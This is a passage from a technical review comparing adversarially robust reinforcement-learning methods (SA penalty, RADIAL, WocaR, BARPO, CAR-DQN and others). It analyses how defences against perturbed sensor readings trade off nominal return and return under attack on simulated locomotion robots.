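The table compares the nominal returns that three groups have published for PPO with and without the SA penalty. The figures in the first column come from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, except those for Humanoid, which come from their 2020 paper.

| Robot | Zhang and colleagues | Oikarinen and colleagues | 17-agent study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 to 3,705 (+17%) | 2,741 to 3,585 (+31%) | 3,081 to 3,518 (+14%) |
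| Walker | 4,472 to 4,487 (0%) | 3,635 to 3,776 (+4%) | 4,662 to 4,875 (+5%) |
| Humanoid | 5,271 to 6,624 (+26%) | not tested | 5,227 to 6,315 (+21%) |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 to 3,632 (−49%) | 5,566 to 4,175 (−25%) | 5,048 to 4,780 (−5%) |
| Ant | 5,687 to 4,292 (−25%) | not tested | 5,381 to 5,367 (0%) |

Whether the penalty raises or lowers nominal return depends more on the robot than on who ran the experiment. The penalty never lowered it on Hopper, the walker or Humanoid, which have to balance on one or two legs, and never raised it on HalfCheetah or Ant, which are harder to topple.

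The size of the effect is much less certain, especially on HalfCheetah. From the first column to the last, the loss shrinks partly because the penalised agent improved by 1,148 points and partly because ordinary PPO scored 2,069 points lower. If the 17-agent study had used a PPO agent that scored 7,117, its penalised agent would have been 33 per cent behind instead of 5. A weak baseline makes the loss in average return look smaller, so confirming that the SA penalty barely lowers average return on HalfCheetah would require a comparison with a better-trained PPO agent.

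### The SA penalty alone and in combination

Andam and colleagues retrained the same three methods and ran 2,328 attackers against each reported agent. Their two September 2026 papers give identical figures for these agents, so the papers count as one retest. The table gives the nominal return, then the return under the strongest attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
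| SA penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL + SA penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR term | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR term + SA penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |

Neither paper gives results for ordinary PPO, so this retest can't show how much average return each method loses compared with no defence. It does show the effect of adding the SA penalty to another method.

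The fourth row shows WocaR without its weighted SA penalty, which Andam and colleagues left out. Their pseudocode lists the penalty, but their search over training settings includes only one robustness weight for WocaR, and the full method needs two. The 17-agent study used the official code, which includes the SA penalty without the state weights, so its WocaR results are closer to the last row.

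Without the penalty, WocaR's term gave almost no protection. Agents trained with the term alone had high nominal returns, but their returns collapsed under attack, much like those of ordinary PPO agents. This makes sense, since the term does nothing to stop a false reading from changing the actor's choices.

Adding the SA penalty to WocaR's term produced the clearest trade-off in either retest:

- On HalfCheetah, nominal return fell by 880 points, or 16 per cent, and return under attack rose by 4,486.
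- On the walker, nominal return fell by 1,603 points, or 25 per cent, and return under attack rose by 4,259.
- On Hopper, nominal return fell by 171 points, or 5 per cent, and return under attack rose by 555.

Whether such an exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If a share p of episodes takes place under the strongest attack and the rest have correct readings, the more robust agent has the higher average when p exceeds

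loss / (loss + gain),

where the loss is in nominal return and the gain is in return under attack. The threshold is 16 per cent of episodes on HalfCheetah, 27 per cent on the walker and 24 per cent on Hopper. An operator who expects attacks in one episode in a hundred would do better on average without the penalty, unless a fall costs more than the points it loses. For RADIAL's walker in the 17-agent study, compared with PPO, the threshold is 96 per cent.

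With RADIAL, the SA penalty raised the return under attack on all three robots. It also raised nominal return by 30 per cent on HalfCheetah and 47 per cent on the walker, but lowered it by 17 per cent on Hopper. Attacks already had little effect on RADIAL's HalfCheetah agent, which scored 4,054 with correct readings, 4,035 under Robust Sarsa at a third of the budget and 4,028 at the full budget. However, its nominal return was the lowest of the five HalfCheetah agents.

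Agents trained with the second penalty surprisingly earned higher nominal return on these two robots. Smoothness may have helped them learn, as Shen and colleagues argued in 2020. But the gains are weak evidence that the penalty itself improves nominal return, because RADIAL alone did so badly on the walker that almost any change might have improved it, and each row reports one agent from a separate search.

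The combinations were not better everywhere. On Hopper, the SA penalty alone scored 1,129 under attack, about the same as when combined with RADIAL (1,054) or WocaR's term (1,151), and its nominal return was 409 to 678 points higher. No Hopper agent in either retest's table scored above 1,300 under the strongest attack, so none of these methods makes agents very robust on that task.

### Two different scores for the same walker

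The retests are hardest to reconcile on the SA penalty for the walker. In the 17-agent study, its nominal return was 4,875 and its lowest return under attack was 997. In the study by Andam and colleagues, the figures were 6,129 and 401, although both studies used a budget of 0.05 and 2 million training steps.

Part of the difference in nominal return probably comes from how each group chose its agent. The 17-agent study reports a median agent, while Andam and colleagues first kept the agents with the best nominal returns from a search over training settings. That search included penalty weights only up to 0.1, a tenth of the largest weight Zhang and colleagues tried, so it may have favoured agents with a fairly weak penalty.

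The robot may also have differed between the studies. Andam and colleagues used version 5 of the walker, whose feet have equal friction. The official code for the older methods runs on an earlier version with a more slippery right foot, and the 17-agent study probably used that version too. Three of the walkers that Andam and colleagues trained, each with a different method, scored above 6,000 with correct readings, while none of the four in the 17-agent table reached 5,000. Because this gap appears across several methods, it is unlikely to come from the SA penalty.

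Part of the difference in scores under attack comes from the attackers used. In the 17-agent study, the walker scored 2,775 under Robust Sarsa, 3,356 under SA-RL and 997 under PA-AD. Without PA-AD, the result would have been close to the 2,908 that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021. The larger test used 2,328 attackers, so there were many more chances to find a weakness, and all three kinds of learned attack reduced the walker's score to about 800 or less.

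However, the two scores are not the same kind of average. The 997 is an ordinary mean over 50 episodes. The 401 is an interquartile mean over 1,000 episodes, which drops the highest and lowest quarters, and the standard deviation across those episodes was 2,097. Such a large spread around such a low score suggests that most walkers fell early while a few finished the course. Suppose every episode scored either 401 or the nominal 6,129. A standard deviation of 2,097 would then require about 16 per cent of episodes to reach the higher score, and the ordinary mean would be

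0.84 · 401 + 0.16 · 6,129 = 1,317.

This is above 997, so the walker that looks less robust may have had the higher expected return under attack, and the two studies may not disagree about its robustness. The same correction would lower the nominal return of 6,129 only slightly, because few of those episodes seem to have ended in a fall.

Each score describes a single agent, so luck in training adds further uncertainty. The safest conclusion is that the SA penalty alone leaves the walker much more vulnerable than it appeared in the 2020 and 2021 tests.

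The choice of agent can also have the opposite effect. For WocaR with the SA penalty, the median walker scored 1,064 under attack in the 17-agent study, while Andam and colleagues' best walker scored 4,444 against far more attackers. They also corrected the original code's unrealistically small budget for the second critic. On HalfCheetah, the SA penalty scored 1,443 in the 17-agent study and 3,796 in theirs. A user who trains and deploys a single agent should expect a score closer to the median.

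### Where robustness cost average return

Together, the retests allow 19 comparisons. Thirteen compare a robust method with ordinary PPO, including the SA penalty on Humanoid, and six compare RADIAL or WocaR's term with and without the SA penalty. Return under attack rose in all 19. The table sorts them by the change in nominal return.

| Nominal return | Robust method compared with PPO | SA penalty added to another method |
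|---|---|---|
| Rose | SA penalty: Humanoid +21%, Hopper +14%, walker +5%; WocaR: Hopper +18%; RADIAL: Hopper +6% | RADIAL: walker +47%, HalfCheetah +30% |
| Stayed the same | SA penalty: Ant | none |
| Fell | SA penalty: HalfCheetah −5%; RADIAL: walker −46%, Ant −19%, HalfCheetah −6%; WocaR: Ant −24%, walker −9%, HalfCheetah −6% | WocaR term: walker −25%, HalfCheetah −16%, Hopper −5%; RADIAL: Hopper −17% |

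Nominal return fell in 11 comparisons, rose in seven and stayed the same in one. The size of the drop has little relation to how much robustness the agent gained. On Ant, the SA penalty raised return under attack by 5,462 points without lowering nominal return, while WocaR raised return under attack by 4,937 points but lowered nominal return by a quarter.

The count does not represent 19 independent experiments. All three gains over PPO on Hopper depend on the same PPO agent, whose score varied by 638 points between episodes, compared with 35 for WocaR's agent. That PPO agent probably fell in some episodes even with correct readings. Its average was close to the 3,167 that Zhang and colleagues reported, so it was not an unusually poor baseline. However, better training might have prevented the falls and so removed much of the gain from robust training.

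The comparisons also use the penalty weight each group chose, so they don't show how much nominal return an agent would lose if its designer raised the weight further to make it more robust.

### What simulated locomotion leaves untested

An episode of 1,000 steps is eight seconds of walking, so fifty episodes last less than seven minutes, and even 1,000 episodes last little more than two hours. A controller that falls once a day with correct readings would probably get a perfect record in either test. In the simulator, a robot that falls also loses only the rewards it would have earned afterwards, whereas a real fall can break one of its legs or injure someone.

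Nominal return in these experiments is the return on the simulated body the agent trained on. It may not predict the average return on a real robot, because the real motors, joints and floor differ from the simulated ones even when every sensor is accurate. A smoother actor might lose a little speed in the simulator and still walk better on the real robot.

*RobustRLlib*, released in October 2026, covers more of these conditions, testing 17 robust algorithms under 273 combinations of disturbances, including false observations, altered actions, changed dynamics and delays. Its PPO methods for false observations are ATLA with and without the SA penalty, so it doesn't add a third retest of the SA penalty alone, RADIAL or WocaR. On average, the robust algorithms did better than standard ones under disturbances, but both did much worse as the disturbances grew stronger. The kind of disturbance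 an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well, so a high return under false observations isn't enough to show that a walker will cope with a heavier leg or a delayed signal.

The retests also cover a narrow range of tasks. All five robots earn most of their reward by staying upright and moving forward, and a regular gait usually needs similar torques in similar postures. By contrast, a vehicle that has to brake when its distance reading falls below a limit must change its action sharply between two nearby states. Penalising such changes could reduce average return far more there than it does on these robots.

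## Why robustness can cost average return

Robust training lowered nominal return in some of the retests and raised it in others. A loss can have two causes. The goals may conflict, so that any policy that does well under attack must give up some return when the readings are correct. Or a policy that does well in both conditions may exist, but training fails to find it. A better algorithm could avoid the loss only in the second case.

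### Two states that need opposite actions

Worst-case and average return can conflict even if an attacker can make the agent mistake only two states for each other. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point per step and spends 90 per cent of its time in states where it always does so. It splits the other 10 per cent equally between two states, A and B, which are so close together that an attacker can report either one as the other. The agent earns the point only by going left in A and only by going right in B.

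With correct readings, an agent that goes left in A and right in B averages 1.00 points per step. An attacker who swaps the two reports makes it choose the wrong action in both states, which lowers its average to 0.90. An agent that chooses at random in A and B averages 0.95 with or without the attack. No agent without memory can guarantee more than that, because the attacker can report A in both states, which makes either action correct only half the time. An agent that takes the correct action with probability p, where p is at least a half, averages 0.90 + 0.10p with correct readings and 1.00 − 0.10p under attack, so increasing p raises the first average by as much as it lowers the second.

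If A is nine times as common as B, the trade-off is much more favourable. An agent that goes left in both states averages 0.99 with or without an attacker, so it gives up 0.01 points when readings are correct and gains 0.09 under attack. Unlike the walker that always sends the same torques, this agent loses little by ignoring the difference between the two states.

A consistency penalty can find these policies. In this example, the performance gap equals the average total variation between the action distributions at the true state and at the worst report. Subtracting λ times that average from the nominal return therefore gives

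(1 − λ)·J(π) + λ·J(π^wc),

which is the average return when a share λ of episodes is under attack. With λ = 0.2, the best policy keeps opposite actions if A and B are equally common, but always goes left if A is nine times as common. On a real robot λ has no such simple meaning, because the penalty is not equal to the gap.

The conflict can be sharper when actions have lasting effects. In the three-state task where Zhang and colleagues closed the performance gap with a coin-flip policy, the states form a ring, and the agent can either stay or move to the next state. Moving earns a point in the first state, and staying earns a point in the other two. Under attack, the agent can earn the full return of 100 starting from the second and third states only by always staying, which earns nothing starting from the first. An agent that stays nine times in ten, whatever state it observes, earns about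 61 starting from the first state, 66 from the second and 63 from the third.

No policy without memory is therefore best from every state. If episodes start equally often in each state, always staying earns 67 points and staying nine times in ten earns 63. If they all start in the first state, always staying is far worse. Zhang and colleagues also used the example to prove that a random policy can do better under attack than any deterministic one. The best deterministic policy earns only 34 from the first state under attack. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

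### When the best policy is also the most robust

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition under which robustness and average return don't conflict. Let Q* be the action-value of the best policy when readings are correct. Suppose that in every state s, all the states in B(s) have the same best action under Q*. A false reading then can't change what the best policy does, so its return under attack equals its nominal return. No other policy can get a higher return even without an attacker, so this policy is best on both measures from every state.

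The condition excludes A and B because their best actions differ. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build this condition into the problem by letting the attacker report only states that share the true state's best action. They call the difference between this problem and the general one "negligible" in complex environments. If they are right, robustness need not reduce average return in most practical tasks.

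Li and colleagues argue that if Q* varies continuously, neighbouring states can have different best actions only near a tie, which is a state where two actions are equally good. They expect complex tasks to have almost no ties. If there are finitely many, the vulnerable states occupy a volume proportional to ε^d, where ε is the perturbation budget and d is the number of readings. For the walker, with 17 readings and a budget of 0.05, ε^d is less than 10⁻²².

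However, ties usually form a boundary. Any continuous path from a region where going left is best to one where going right is best must cross a tie. With two or more readings, the ties can't be just a finite set of points, because a path could go around them. The volume of states open to attack is then roughly proportional to ε. Suppose the walker's 17 normalised readings were independent and followed a standard normal distribution. An attacker could change the best action in 4 per cent of states if it depended only on the sign of one reading, and in 16 per cent if it depended on the sign of the sum of all 17. Li and colleagues' one-dimensional example, which they use for another theorem, has such a boundary. Attackable states with a total length of about 2ε remain there however accurate the agent's Q becomes.

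The condition also doesn't suit continuous torques. The proofs in both papers assume finitely many actions, although the 2025 experiments include simulated robots. If the best torque changes even slightly with the pole's tilt, two different tilts never have exactly the same best torque, so the condition fails nearly everywhere.

A better reason to expect little conflict is that mistakes near a tie are cheap. Suppose that replacing s with any state in B(s) changes Q* by at most δ for every action. Taking the best action for the reported state then costs at most 2δ, and the whole attack costs the best policy at most

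2δ/(1 − γ).

This holds for continuous torques too. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 20 points, while the return can't exceed 100 if rewards are at most 1. So a serious conflict requires neighbouring states in which the same action has very different consequences, such as those on either side of a cliff edge. A walking robot may encounter such states whenever a foot is about to touch the ground.

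Video games with tiny changes to the image probably come close to satisfying the condition. Li and colleagues tested four Atari games in which the attacker could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. Their agents have no actor; a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q for each possible move, and the agent takes the move with the highest estimate. Ordinary training makes the average error of these estimates small, but the error can still be large at some images close to those the agent sees. Li and colleagues proved that a Q function can be arbitrarily accurate on average and still have a misleading state near every true state.

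Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore targets the largest errors. For each stored transition, it searches for the image ŝ in B(s) that maximises

| r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a) |,

and it gives the worst transitions in the batch more weight. This is partly a consistency penalty on Q, since it moves the estimates at all nearby images towards one target. On RoadRunner, agents trained on the average error scored 43,795 without an attack and zero under it. CAR-DQN scored 49,500 and 48,050. The attacks used gradient searches, but convex relaxation also certified that no perturbation could change the chosen move in about 95 per cent of frames. In this game, at least, robustness had no visible cost.

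### Training that stalls at a poor policy

Even where a good robust policy exists, it may be hard to find. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attacker can compute the most harmful attack on a fixed policy in polynomial time, but that finding the best defence against false observations is NP-hard, even approximately. It models defence as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker then responds to it. The hardness result applies to the most difficult tasks, and it doesn't show that the walker is one of them.

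*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* gives more direct evidence. It compares ordinary PPO with ARPO (adversarially robust policy optimisation), which trains the agent to maximise its return under the strongest attacker, and with a variant called BARPO. The table gives each method's nominal return, then its lowest return under six attacks.

| Training objective | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
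|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return (PPO) | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| ARPO | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| ARPO plus ordinary return | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 5,390 / 1,185 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

ARPO lowered nominal return by between 32 per cent, on Hopper, and 72 per cent, on HalfCheetah. Losses this large weren't necessary for the robustness it gained, because in the same study agents trained with the SA penalty had higher nominal return and higher return under attack than ARPO on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. Adding nominal return to ARPO's objective also raised both measures on every robot except Ant, where nominal return more than tripled but return under attack fell by 463 points.

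The study attributes ARPO's losses to learning getting stuck at robust but poor policies, where every small change lowers the return under attack. It proves that this can happen in a task with two states and two actions. In everyday terms, the agent can either make an effort or rest. In the good state it earns 0.5 points either way, and its chance of staying there is 80 per cent with effort and 1 per cent with rest. In the bad state it loses 0.45 points with effort and 0.1 with rest, but its chance of reaching the good state is 30 per cent with effort and 1 per cent with rest. The attacker can make the agent observe the good state as the bad one and the bad state as the good one.

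Effort is the best action in both states, so this task satisfies Li and colleagues' condition. With γ = 0.9 and equally likely starting states, an agent that always makes an effort has a return of 1.03 and one that always rests has a return of −0.65, with or without an attack.

Suppose the resting agent makes an effort one time in ten when the reported state is good. With correct readings, this raises its return to −0.62, so ordinary training can improve from there. Under attack, the agent makes that effort in the bad state instead, and its return falls to −0.82. Making an effort one time in ten regardless of the reported state also lowers its return, to −0.78, because occasional effort loses more reward than it gains. The agent would have to change its behaviour a lot before its return improved, but gradient training moves in small steps. About a third of the initial policies in the study's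 simulation ended up at the poor policy.

BARPO replaces the strongest attacker with one searching for the report that changes the action distribution most. The SA penalty uses the same search but penalises the change, whereas BARPO trains the agent to earn a high return on the reports the search finds. The version in the table also trains the agent for ordinary return.

In the two-state task, this attacker always swaps the reports if the agent treats them differently, whether or not swapping does any harm. The resting agent can therefore benefit from making an effort when the report is "bad", because it is then in the good state. Its return under this attack rises to −0.62, and learning can continue. The strongest attacker would have stopped swapping and lowered the return to −0.82.

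Training against a predictable attacker can also lower the return with correct readings. If A and B need opposite actions, an agent trained only against constant swapping would learn to go right when the reading is A, because the true state is then B. It would average 1.00 under that attack and 0.90 with correct readings. Including the ordinary return in training discourages this, but BARPO can't remove a real conflict between robustness and ordinary return.

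The study justifies its choice of attacker with a theorem about attacks that lower the return by gradient steps. When these attacks are small, the loss of return is at least roughly proportional to the KL divergence they cause. But the perturbed state that causes the largest divergence need not do the most harm. MAD, which also searches for the largest divergence, lowered the PPO walker's score only from 4,662 to 4,507, while PA-AD lowered it to 336. BARPO therefore probably succeeds partly because its training attacker is weak enough for the agent to keep learning.

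BARPO had the highest return under attack on all four robots, ahead of ARPO, the SA penalty, RADIAL and WocaR. Its lead over the SA penalty was only 54 points on Hopper but 1,702 on the walker. BARPO's nominal return was 20 per cent higher than PPO's on Hopper and 2 per cent higher on the walker, but 4 per cent lower on HalfCheetah and 7 per cent lower on Ant.

Some signs of a trade-off remain. ARPO with the ordinary return had a slightly higher nominal return than BARPO on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, though it was much less robust on the last two. The SA penalty also had a higher nominal return than BARPO on the walker and Ant. Removing the ordinary return from BARPO raised return under attack to roughly 3,500 on the walker and 3,300 on HalfCheetah, but lowered nominal return to about 4,300 and 3,600. These agents may be close to the point where improving one return means lowering the other,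 or training may have stopped at different imperfect policies. It is unclear which, because nobody knows the best attainable returns on these robots. The study's PPO baseline for HalfCheetah was also well below the scores that other groups have reached.

### When smoothing helps the agent learn

Neither explanation covers the cases where nominal return rises. Adding a penalty can't increase the highest nominal return an actor can reach. If a penalised agent reliably scores higher with correct readings, ordinary training must have stopped short of that maximum, and the penalty must have helped the agent get closer to it.

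A consistency penalty could raise or lower average return when advantage estimates are noisy. Suppose an action has a true advantage of 1 in a certain state, but the estimate from one batch has a standard deviation of 2. The estimate has the wrong sign 31 per cent of the time. The penalty makes the actor behave similarly in neighbouring states, which in effect pools their estimates. If ten neighbouring states have the same true advantage and independent errors, the average of their estimates has the wrong sign only 6 per cent of the time. But if the opposite action is better in half of those states, the average tends towards zero and the actor can't learn to treat them differently.

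Smoothing should therefore help most when data are scarce or noisy, and it may do harm once the agent has enough data to learn fine distinctions. The evidence fits this pattern fairly well. Shen and colleagues found their gains after short training runs, and Zhang and colleagues found their largest gains where the ordinary agent had learned badly. The SA penalty's largest loss came against the strongest PPO baseline.

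Zhang and colleagues point out that the two DDPG tasks with clear gains, Ant and the walker, have many sensor readings. The number of readings can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty brought no gain on Ant with PPO. Longer training would be a more informative test, because an advantage from pooling noisy estimates should shrink as data accumulate, whereas a loss from conflicting goals should remain.

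These effects can also cancel out. An agent might gain 500 points because smoothing helps it learn and lose 500 because it reacts too weakly in a few important states. Its nominal return would look unaffected by the penalty, although a better algorithm might keep the gain without the loss.

### Choosing a policy after deployment

Where the goals do conflict, a policy without memory has to fix the trade-off in advance. In the A and B example, earlier readings might reveal the agent's true state, so an agent with memory could sometimes avoid the choice. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tested a method that uses memory this way. The agent keeps a list of all the true states consistent with its past observations and actions, then takes the action whose lowest value over those states is highest.

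Suppose a third action earned 0.6 points in both A and B. If the agent couldn't rule out either state, it would choose this action and average 0.96 points whether or not anyone was attacking. With correct readings, it would lose an average of 0.04 points because it couldn't know they were correct. Venkatesh and colleagues found this kind of excessive caution in a small grid task, where the list of possible states rarely narrowed to one. Across that task, a continuous version of it and a pole-balancing task, most of the protection came from applying the cautious rule at test time, and training with it added less. The rule also requires extra computation at every decision.

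Instead of being cautious at every step, an agent can learn from experience whether it is under attack. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, argue that preparing only for the strongest attacker is wasteful when most episodes involve a weak attacker or none. Their method, PROTECTED, keeps a small set of trained policies and draws one at random for each episode. It chooses policy i with a probability proportional to

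exp( η·(sum of R̂ᵢ over past episodes) ),

where η controls how quickly the method adapts. R̂ᵢ is zero in episodes that used another policy. Otherwise it is the episode's return divided by the probability of choosing policy i, which corrects for policies that the agent seldom tries.

An agent facing A and B could keep both the ordinary policy and its exact reverse, and learn which to use. If the readings are correct, it soon settles on the ordinary policy and averages nearly 1.00. If an attacker swaps the readings in every episode, it settles on the reverse and again averages nearly 1.00. If the attacker swaps them unpredictably in half the episodes, the agent averages about 0.95, the same as choosing at random in A and B. Against attacks like these, adaptation therefore removes most of the conflict between worst-case and average return once the agent has had time to learn.

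The guarantee compares the agent with the best single policy in its set, chosen with hindsight. With K policies, T episodes and H steps per episode, each worth between 0 and 1 point, its expected shortfall per episode is at most

2H·√( K·log K / T ).

For five policies and 1,000 steps, this limit falls to 50 points only after nearly 13,000 episodes, or about 29 hours of simulated walking. Adaptation may be much faster in practice, since the limit must hold for every possible sequence of attackers.

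The agent can also fall short if none of its policies suits the attacker it meets. Liu and colleagues therefore add policies one at a time during training, seeking ones that beat every mixture of the existing policies against at least one attacker. They prove that some finite set always contains a best response to every attacker, though it may be very large. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can always keep up with the best of all possible policies. Their counterexample relies on an attacker that makes the agent confuse states with very different rewards and dynamics, as in A and B, and they suggest that the result may not apply to small perturbations in smooth tasks.

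Liu and colleagues report better returns than earlier methods on simulated robots, both with and without attacks. But the guarantee holds only if the attacker doesn't know which policy the agent has drawn. An attacker who recognised the policy from the robot's gait could choose the worst perturbation for it each time, limiting the agent with the ordinary and reverse policies to 0.90. The agent also has to go through bad episodes to learn from them, which is a serious drawback if one fall can break the robot.
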